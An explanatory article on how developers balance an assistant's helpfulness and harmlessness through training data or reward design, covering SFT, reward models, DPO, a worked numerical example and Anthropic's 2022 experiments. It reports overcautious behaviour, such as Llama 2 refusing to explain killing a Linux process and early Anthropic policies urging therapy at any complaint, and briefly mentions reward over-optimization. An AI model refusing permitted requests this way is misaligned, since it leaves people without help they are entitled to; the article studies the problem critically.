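# Setting a language model's value trade-offs by choosing training data or by designing rewards

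## Two ways to set a model's priorities

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it further to answer requests, and this training also determines how the assistant behaves when two good aims conflict. One much-studied pair of aims is helpfulness (how well a reply serves the user's request) and harmlessness (how far the reply avoids enabling or causing harm). A developer can set the balance between them by choosing the examples the model learns from, or by changing the reward or loss, the number that scores the model's behaviour during training.

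Suppose a user asks which strategies car thieves find most effective. A full answer, with tools and steps for particular cars, would be the most useful to a novelist or a worried owner, but also to a thief. A refusal would withhold the information from all of them. A partial answer, which outlines the well-known methods, would give the owner most of what they need but tell the thief little that a newspaper would not. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's models used to refuse outright when a prompt came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. The newer policy allows a broad overview of car thieves' methods but rules out detail that would make a crime materially easier to commit.

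A few words of context can change the right answer to a request. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal reply lists them, even though nothing in the chat proves that the user owns a shop, and the example of a bad reply is "I can't help with that". Borderline prompts like this one resemble harmful requests but deserve an answer, or people disagree about what the right answer is. Developers acknowledge the problem in their published principles. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful" while also honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Neither phrase by itself determines how a model replies to the shop owner, so the reply has to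 come from training.

### How post-training works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. The classic recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), used about 10,000 example replies, then comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and a million comparisons. As of 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. These larger recipes still include the same basic steps.

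Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good replies and trains the model to imitate the replies by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example reply, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over replies. The loss falls as the policy gives the example reply more probability. If the example reply to the car-thief prompt is a refusal, training makes refusals more likely on that prompt and similar ones. SFT gives the model no information about how much worse the alternative replies were.

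A preference pair consists of two replies to one prompt, with a label marking which is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two separate sets of pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text task and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply.

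From such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives a reply a single score. The usual loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The score is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's parameters. The chosen reply is $y_c$ and the rejected reply is $y_r$. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into the probability that the judge prefers the higher-scoring reply. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. Training averages the loss over all the pairs and raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's wherever the network ranks a pair wrongly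 or too weakly.

The labels already combine helpfulness and harmlessness, so the resulting score has no separate entries for them. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of labels. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on one of the two values, it did much worse than chance on comparisons about the other.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. The objective is

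$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a set $\mathcal{D}$ and replies $y$ from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes the usual failure, over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality of the replies peaks and then declines. It is less clear how strong the penalty needs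 to be. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 and suspected they didn't need it.

This objective has an exact solution, from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes that factor grow faster, so the same rewards can produce a mild preference for refusing or a nearly absolute one. The penalty for drifting from the original model, which $\beta$ controls, therefore helps set the model's priorities.

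Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the solution into a shortcut. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is the same for both replies in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

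In standard DPO, the developer trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly sampled replies. There is no separate score to which the developer could attach a rule or a limit, so the developer can set the balance between values only through the pairs, their labels, their weights and $\beta$.

### Choices in the data

A developer who works through the data decides:

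- Which prompts to include. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user voiced any displeasure. They partly cured this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.
- Which replies to show. The example under the car-thief prompt may be a manual, an outline or a refusal. Filtering, which keeps only the examples that pass a test, belongs here too: Yuan and colleagues had a model with access to the written policy discard unsafe replies before SFT. Gaps matter as much as contents. Because Anthropic's crowdworkers marked the more harmful reply and let the conversation continue from it, the data held little about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.
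- Which label to put on a disputed pair. One annotator prefers the outline and another the refusal. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, put the usual ceiling on agreement between human labellers at 70–80%. A majority vote, a written guideline or a decision to drop the pair will settle the matter, each in its own way.
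- What proportions to use. This is the data mix. Anthropic's first round of collection was nearly even, with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 for harmlessness. Over all three rounds the totals came to 118,000 and 44,000, since the later rounds gathered almost nothing but helpfulness data. A mix can be a by-product of how collection went.

Data need not take the form of chats. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer continues training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text.

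### Choices in the reward

The developer can instead leave the data unchanged and have two graders score every reply, $h$ for helpfulness and $s$ for safety. The developer still has to combine the scores. The earlier methods that Yuan and colleagues survey, together with their own, cover the main options.

The simplest way to combine a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$ is a weighted sum, $w_h h + w_s s$. The weights set how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety, so a helpful enough reply can offset a poor safety score. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, instead maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a ceiling. The developer chooses the ceiling, and the training process finds the penalty that enforces it. With written rules, a grader checks each reply against separate clauses of a policy and converts the results into points. Yuan and colleagues use a product, $h \cdot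 s$. A severe violation sets $s$ to zero, so the reply gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but empty reply gets little.

A loss weight multiplies the training error on one kind of example, and it resembles both a change of data mix and a change of reward. With $n_h$ helpfulness pairs of average loss $L_h$, and $n_s$ harmlessness pairs of average loss $L_s$ and loss weight $\lambda$, the total loss is $n_h L_h + \lambda n_s L_s$. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore has the same effect on the total as including every harmlessness pair twice. As with a change of reward, though, the developer edits the objective and leaves the dataset alone, so someone who reads only the dataset won't notice the change. A loss weight still differs from a reward weight, which trades two scores of the same reply against each other, and from new data, because it adds no new situations.

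In practice, the two methods overlap. Reward models learn from preference pairs, so relabelling the pairs changes the reward, and developers often use reward models to filter data. This makes it hard to tell which method caused a problem. Meta's Llama 2 chat models became notorious in 2023 for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program, and critics blamed too much reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert disagrees, attributing the behavior to the training method together with the team's guidelines for curating data, with some contribution from deployment settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the chat). Lambert says the accepted remedy is to modify the training data.

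### How to measure the balance

Over-refusal is declining a request that was safe to answer, as with the Linux process. The over-refusal rate, which some papers call the false refusal rate, is the share of safe prompts that a model declines. The matching measure for harmlessness is the rate of unsafe replies, the share that a human or a grading model judges to violate a safety policy. Evaluators need both because either one alone is easy to get a perfect score on. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short companion to the paper, notes that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything", but that model's over-refusal rate would be 100%. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A reader also needs the rate of unsafe replies before and after to judge that figure.

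Grading partial answers requires a finer scale. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade helpfulness from 1, for a reply of no value such as a bare refusal, to 4, for a full answer. They averaged these grades over safe replies only, so a dangerous reply cannot raise the score, however useful it is. This also means that two models' averages cover different sets of replies.

The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges prefer one model's reply to another's. Bai and colleagues convert win rates into Elo scores, which are also used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The conversion is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale. What a win rate measures depends on the question judges are asked. Judges asked to pick the more helpful reply may pick a dangerous one, so Yuan and colleagues also asked their reviewers which reply struck the right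 balance. This question covers the trade-off, and the reviewers decide what the right balance is.

A frontier plot shows both values at once. Each model is a point, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, and the frontier joins the models that no other model beats on both. A new reward weight or data mix may only move a model along the frontier, changing its priorities, while a better method moves the frontier outward. Zhou and colleagues' results for reward models show both patterns. Across the 19 models on their leaderboard, the weakest judge both values poorly, yet among the top ten the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.57. Ten models is a small sample, however, and selecting them by overall score would by itself lower the correlation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov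 and colleagues, 2024) lists the poor understanding of trade-offs between safety and performance among its 18 open challenges.

Plotting a model as a single point can also mislead, because an average can hide inconsistent behaviour. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on matched prompts that keep the task fixed and vary the apparent intent. Some models that looked safe overall flipped their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

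Any experiment on this balance therefore raises four questions. The first is what the developers changed and what they held fixed. If they introduced new example replies and a new reward together, researchers cannot attribute the result to either one alone. The second is how the change affected both values, not only the one it targeted. The third is who could check the decision, since a company may publish its dataset, its reward, both or neither. The fourth is what else changed in the model. A model that refuses less may also have become more long-winded, more flattering or worse at mathematics, and the safety and over-refusal scores would not measure these changes.

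## A worked example: one request, three possible replies

Suppose the model can give only three replies to the car-thief request: the full answer, the partial answer or a refusal. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness $h$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harm $c$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

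The developer scores each reply with $r = h - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the reward weight on harm, and sets the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.2.

### Changing the reward weight

The exact solution given earlier, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, has a short proof. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reinforcement learning objective on a single prompt, and replace the reward in it with $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. This leaves

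$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum this way, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the same proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as an update of beliefs in which the original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior.

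With $\lambda = 1$ the three rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1, 2 and 0.5, whose exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.65. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.33, which add up to 3.91. The shares are therefore about 35%, 57% and 8%. Other weights work the same way:

| Reward weight $\lambda$ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
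| 1 | 34.8% | 56.8% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 69.7% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 47.6% | 52.3% |

Raising $\lambda$ by 1 divides the odds of a full answer against a partial one by about 20, but divides the odds of a partial answer against a refusal by only about 2.7. The partial answer is the most common reply when $\lambda$ is between roughly 0.84 and 2.9. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 3 removes the remaining full answers, which were 2% of replies, but it also turns 22 percentage points of partial answers into refusals.

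The model mixes its replies only because of the KL penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty, the partial answer has the highest reward, so the optimal model would always give it. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, always giving the partial answer scores 0.16 (0.40 in reward minus 0.24 in penalty), compared with 0.24 for the untouched model and 0.27 for the best mix.

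### Filtering as an all-or-nothing reward

A developer who sets the trade-off by choosing training data might sample 1,000 replies from the starting model, discard every reply with harm above 0.3, and fine-tune the model on the rest. This removes all 500 full answers and leaves 300 partial answers and 200 refusals. SFT moves the model toward the proportions in its training examples, so a model that fits them exactly gives 0% full answers, 60% partial answers and 40% refusals.

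A reward can produce the same result if it is zero for every reply that passes the test and minus infinity for every reply that fails. The exponential factor is one for passing replies and zero for failing ones, so failing replies get zero probability and the rest keep their original ratio of three to two. Korbak and colleagues describe the same target for a chatbot that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. A finite penalty can have nearly the same effect. With $\beta = 0.2$, deducting one point cuts full answers to 0.7% of replies.

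Fine-tuning on filtered replies is thus a form of reward training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the case where each kept example has a reward of +1 and the rest drop out. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, put the connection as a bound: SFT on curated data maximises a lower limit on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse. The reason is that any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. Let $b(y)$ be 1 for a reply that passes and 0 for one that fails, and let $u$ be $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

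$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,b(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

The left side is the share of the policy's replies that pass the test. On the right side, only the average of $\log\pi(y)$ over kept samples from the starting model changes during training, and SFT raises that average. In the example, both sides equal 0.5 before training. After training, every reply passes, so the left side is 1, but the right side is only 0.85. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the model that generated the data. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by adding importance weights to the examples.

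A weighted sum can also produce almost the same shares as the filter. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the partial answer and the refusal both have a reward of 0.1, so the ratio between them stays the same, and the shares are 0.4%, 59.8% and 39.8%. Nobody could tell from this prompt alone which method the developer used.

The filter and the weighted sum give different results on a second prompt, where the replies have the same starting probabilities and helpfulness but only a quarter of the harm (0.2, 0.05 and 0). All three replies now pass the filter, so the model stays at 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted sum with $\lambda = 2.5$ gives 63%, 33% and 3%. The filtered model still refuses a nearly safe request 20% of the time, because a test for harm never discards a refusal. To remove those refusals, the developer needs a second test, such as a minimum helpfulness of 0.5. On the original prompt, the two tests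 together would leave only the partial answer.

Changing the filter's ceiling also changes the split more abruptly than changing $\lambda$ does. Any ceiling from 0.2 up to just below 0.8 gives the same 0/60/40 split on the original prompt. A ceiling of 0.1 leaves only refusals, and one of 0.8 lets everything through.

### Weights across prompts and weights within a reply

Suppose the developer cares more about dangerous requests and gives them three times the weight in training. This sounds like raising $\lambda$, but it is a different operation. Let $w_x$ be the weight on prompt $x$, multiplying that prompt's whole objective, including its KL penalty. By the identity above, the total is

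$$\sum_x w_x J_x(\pi) = \beta\sum_x w_x \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\sum_x w_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first sum does not depend on the policy. The second is smallest when every divergence in it is zero. An unlimited model, one that can set its reply probabilities on each prompt independently, can make them all zero at once, whatever the positive weights are. Tripling the weight on the car-thief prompt at $\lambda = 1$ raises its best possible contribution from 0.27 to 0.82 and leaves the shares at 35/57/8. The reward weight $\lambda$, in contrast, sits inside $r$ and so changes $\pi^*$ itself, on every prompt where the possible replies differ in harm. (Where they don't differ, $\lambda$ subtracts the same amount from each reply, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift leaves the optimum alone.)

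The proof holds only if the weight multiplies the penalty as well as the reward. Multiplying the reward alone by three has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three, and the shares become 7.6%, 91.7% and 0.7%. Including a prompt three times in the dataset multiplies both terms, since each copy adds its own reward and penalty. So for an unlimited model, the data mix has no effect on the trade-off, provided that every kind of prompt appears at least once.

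The data mix matters because no real model is unlimited. Suppose a model cannot tell the car-thief prompt from a harmless look-alike, whose replies have the same starting probabilities and helpfulness but do no harm, so it has to treat both prompts alike. If a share $m$ of the training prompts is the harmful kind, the average reward for a reply is $h - m\lambda c$. The best policy is then the one for a reward weight of $m\lambda$, so changing the mix has the same effect as changing the weight. With $\lambda$ at 3 and one harmful prompt in three, the model behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1 and gives full answers 35% of the time. With two in three, it behaves as if $\lambda$ were 2 and gives them 2% of the time. A model that separates the two prompts perfectly would give full answers 92% of the time on the harmless one and almost never on the harmful one, whatever the mix.

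Most cases lie in between. A model may separate the clear prompts and still treat an unclear one like those in whichever group was larger in training. Greater capacity should make a model less sensitive to the mix, and Bai and colleagues tested this prediction across model sizes in 2022. Stopping training early has a similar effect to limited capacity, because heavily weighted prompts change the parameters more at each step. The policy will then have moved further toward its optimum on those prompts than on the rest.

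Labels on disputed pairs are different, because they carry the trade-off itself. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers the partial answer to the full one, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{partial})}{\pi^*(\text{full})} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ the exponent is 5, so small shifts of opinion have large effects. The gaps for $\lambda = 0$, $1$ and $3$ correspond to 40%, 55% and 80% of labellers preferring the partial answer. Moving from 40% to 55% changes the odds of a full answer against a partial one from about 12:1 to about 3:5. Using three copies of every label changes neither $p$ nor an unlimited model. But if the developer triples only the labels that favour the partial answer, 55% becomes 79%, which amounts to relabelling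 the data.

### Three copies, or a loss weight of three

For a limited model, weights across examples do matter, and the developer can apply them by sampling some examples more often or by giving them a larger loss weight. The two are the same calculation on average, by the formula for the total loss given earlier. Suppose 10 of 100 examples are borderline, and let $g_o$ and $g_b$ be the average gradients (the directions in which training pushes the parameters) of the ordinary and borderline examples. With a loss weight of three on the borderline examples, the average step is $0.9\,g_o + 0.3\,g_b$. If the developer instead samples each borderline example three times as often as an ordinary one, a quarter of the draws are borderline, and the average step is $0.75\,g_o + 0.25\,g_b$. The first step is 1.2 times the second and has the same direction, so a small change in the learning rate (the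 size of each step) removes the difference.

However, training rarely computes that average exactly. It estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Suppose that only the borderline examples still contribute to the gradient, and that we rescale the weights to remove the factor of 1.2. Frequent sampling then gives a push of size 1 on one draw in four, while the loss weight gives a push of 2.5 on one draw in ten. The average push is 0.25 either way, but its variance is three times as large with the loss weight.

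*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that this extra noise can change where training ends. In its simplest example, a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and its loss has two valleys, one at −1 for the first group of data and a deeper one at 1 for the second. The second group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the dataset, so its examples get a loss weight of 6 to correct the imbalance. With a learning rate of 0.5, each example from the second group multiplies the parameter's distance from the bottom of the deeper valley by $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$ when the parameter is nearby, so it lands on the other side, twice as far away. Starting from 1.1, successive draws from that group take it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which is in the wrong valley, and the lightly weighted first group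 keeps it there. With resampling, each such draw halves the distance instead. Under the paper's stability conditions, training stays near the right valley for learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to one third with the loss weight.

They also tried both methods on real data, predicting which bank clients would take out a term deposit. "No" outnumbered "yes" by almost eight to one. They measured how well a small network ranked the two kinds of client, with 1 being perfect. Averaged over ten runs, resampling scored 0.952, weighting the loss 0.931 and no correction 0.928.

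A second difficulty is that loss weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with loss weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images were classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. When a network can fit every training example, there is no trade-off between examples for the weights to settle. Removing examples from one class still shifted the predictions, and giving that class's remaining examples more weight to compensate did not shift them back.

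Preference data can have the same problem. If each pair carries a single label, the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap in reward becomes. A network with enough capacity can satisfy every label, and a loss weight then mainly affects how quickly it does so. Two findings by Byrd and Lipton make this less of a concern. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, although the strength of the penalty then unintentionally affected the trade-off too. And when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas three or four passes are normal. Loss weights therefore still work for a developer who makes only a few passes.

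### Newer tests, including language models

Both studies are old and used classifiers and other small models rather than chat assistants. Later work supports the general picture but has found some exceptions.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the middle ground, where a model has fewer adjustable parameters than examples but not far fewer. They retrained only the last layer of image classifiers and, for a simplified version, derived the loss weight that equalises the errors on a rare class and a common one. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual rule gives it a weight of 4. With one parameter for every five examples, their formula gives 7. With two, no finite weight equalises the errors. The right loss weight therefore depends on the size of the model as well as the data, so a weight that worked for one model may be wrong for a larger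 one.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated sampling with loss weights in translation models trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs for French or Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent when training uses the full gradient, and that sampling gives less noisy gradient estimates otherwise. In the experiments, the variance of the gradient's size was 0.62 with sampling and 2.25 with loss weights. Sampling learned Romanian faster but also overfitted it sooner, because the model kept seeing the same small set of sentences. Given enough training, the two methods reached the same validation loss.

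The most recent test suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on general knowledge and mathematics, in a fixed ratio of seven to one. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics, with the same data in the same order, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 31.4 to 32.3. Increasing the share of mathematics in the data instead gave worse trade-offs between the two subjects over most of the range they tried.

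This does not contradict An and colleagues, because the two experiments held different things fixed. An and colleagues fixed the objective and asked which method reached it more reliably. The 2026 experiment fixed the number of training tokens, so every extra page of mathematics displaced a page of general knowledge, whereas a loss weight displaced nothing. A developer who adds refusals to a training set of fixed size must likewise leave out other examples. The evidence is still indirect for helpfulness and harmlessness, because knowledge and mathematics are skills that one model can improve together, and most of the reported scores come from single runs. The researchers also warn against reading their gains as evidence of improved safety.

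### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot reach

In the example so far, the partial answer had the highest reward for some values of $\lambda$ because it was a good compromise. Suppose instead that it has a harm of 0.5, with everything else unchanged. It then beats the full answer only if $\lambda$ is above 1.33, and it beats the refusal only if $\lambda$ is below 1. No value satisfies both conditions, so the partial answer never has the highest reward. Its share of replies peaks at about 24%, below the 30% it started with.

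On a frontier plot, this partial answer lies below the straight line between the full answer and the refusal, so the frontier curves inward there. Whatever the weights, either the full answer or the refusal has a higher weighted sum than the partial answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to single-number rewards partly because changing the weights alone cannot recover such policies.

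Other rules can select the partial answer. A filter that requires harm below 0.6 and helpfulness above 0.5 would keep only that reply. A product of helpfulness and harmlessness (one minus harm) would rank it first, with 0.3 against 0.2 for the full answer and 0.1 for the refusal. But non-linear rewards can be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores several that could in principle reach such compromises and reports practical failures, including estimates too noisy for the training algorithm to control.

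How much the limit matters depends on whether the developer cares about averages or individual replies. A policy that gave the full answer 62.5% of the time and refused otherwise would average the same harm as the weak partial answer, 0.5, with slightly more helpfulness, 0.66 against 0.60. A developer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by missing the partial answer. But under that policy, users would get either a manual or a refusal by chance, and a developer who wants every reply to be moderate needs some method other than adjusting $\lambda$.

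Experiments on language models suggest that the problem occurs in practice. *ParetoHqD* (2025) compared its own method, which fine-tunes on selected high-quality examples, with several weighted-sum methods. The weighted-sum methods covered only a limited part of the frontier, and some of them produced degenerate text, which the paper attributes to training on conflicting patterns. These comparisons come from the developers of the competing method, and they do not separate the geometric limit from ordinary training failures.

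## Anthropic's 2022 test of data proportions against loss weights

If the data mix matters because model capacity is limited, larger models should be less sensitive to it. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues tested this with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Using the same pool of preference pairs, they varied the proportions of the training data in one experiment and the loss weight in another. Anthropic published the pairs as HH-RLHF. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count over 28,000 downloads of the dataset a month as of October 2026 and more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

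### Changing the proportions

For the first experiment, the researchers built eleven training sets of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%. Because the size was fixed, each added harmlessness comparison replaced a helpfulness one. They then measured accuracy as how often, on pairs held back from training, the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that crowdworkers had judged better.

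The worse-than-chance scores came from the two extremes, where a model had trained on only one value. Such a model must have learned something that led it to wrong answers on the other value. A likely example is willingness to answer, which usually makes a reply more helpful but makes it more dangerous when the request is harmful.

Adding a small share of the missing kind of data fixed most of this in the larger models. Bai and colleagues found that the large models' average of the two accuracies rose steeply once the mix included a little of both kinds of data, then stayed nearly flat across the middle. The small models' average rose gradually to a distinct peak in the middle. Developers therefore had to get the proportions about right for a small reward model but could use a wide range of mixes for a large one.

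### Changing the loss weight

The second experiment kept all the data and multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising this multiplier from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model.

Weights of 2 and 3 on the harmlessness loss gave better average accuracy than a weight of 1, possibly because the two datasets differed in size. At that stage Anthropic had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 for harmlessness. If each comparison counts once before weighting, harmlessness makes up 31% of the total loss at a weight of 1, 48% at 2, 58% at 3 and 82% at 10. The best weights gave the two values roughly equal shares of the loss.

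These results do not show which method is better, because the two experiments held different things fixed. A mix with 80% harmlessness data contains only 8,400 helpfulness comparisons, while a loss weight of 10 puts about the same emphasis on harmlessness but keeps all 96,000. Some of the accuracy lost at the extremes of the first experiment must come from having so few examples of one kind. Nobody on the project ran a fair test that matched both the emphasis and the data. The reward models also saw each comparison only once, so the weights had little time to lose their effect the way they did in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs.

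Model size did have the same effect in both experiments. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model may first classify the request and then score the reply by the standard that suits it. This corresponds to the model in the worked example that can tell the car-thief prompt from its harmless look-alike and is unaffected by the data mix.

HH-RLHF, however, makes it unusually easy to tell helpfulness prompts from harmlessness prompts. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an outside audit of the dataset, found almost no subjects in common between the helpfulness half, which is full of cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness half, which is full of slurs and crime. The held-out pairs came from the same two pools, so they probably included few borderline prompts, where even a large model would struggle to tell which standard applies. Meta and Alibaba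 later deliberately added such prompts to their training mixes.

Accuracy on held-out pairs also measures the reward model, not an assistant trained with it. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the replies that score highest, and those can be of a kind that rarely occurs in the test pairs.

### The over-cautious assistant

To find out why their early policies kept recommending therapy, Bai and colleagues scored a policy's replies to helpfulness prompts and harmlessness prompts separately. Compared with the scores the reward model gave the original comparison data, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the top tail and its helpfulness scores were in the ordinary range. Training had therefore optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

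Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and the policy only has to recognise a harmful request to use it well. A helpful reply requires knowledge and skill on every new subject.

Collecting more harmlessness comparisons of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the crowdworkers had steered every conversation toward the more harmful reply. Anthropic had chosen this design to see how badly the model could be made to behave. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. The data contained almost no guidance on how to do that after the first turn of a conversation. In early trials of the opposite instruction, workers who had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply sometimes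 got confused and mislabelled pairs.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem without new labels or a new reward formula. In the worked example, the weights on different prompts don't affect an unlimited policy that has finished training. They made a difference here, presumably because training had stopped well short of the best policy on helpfulness.

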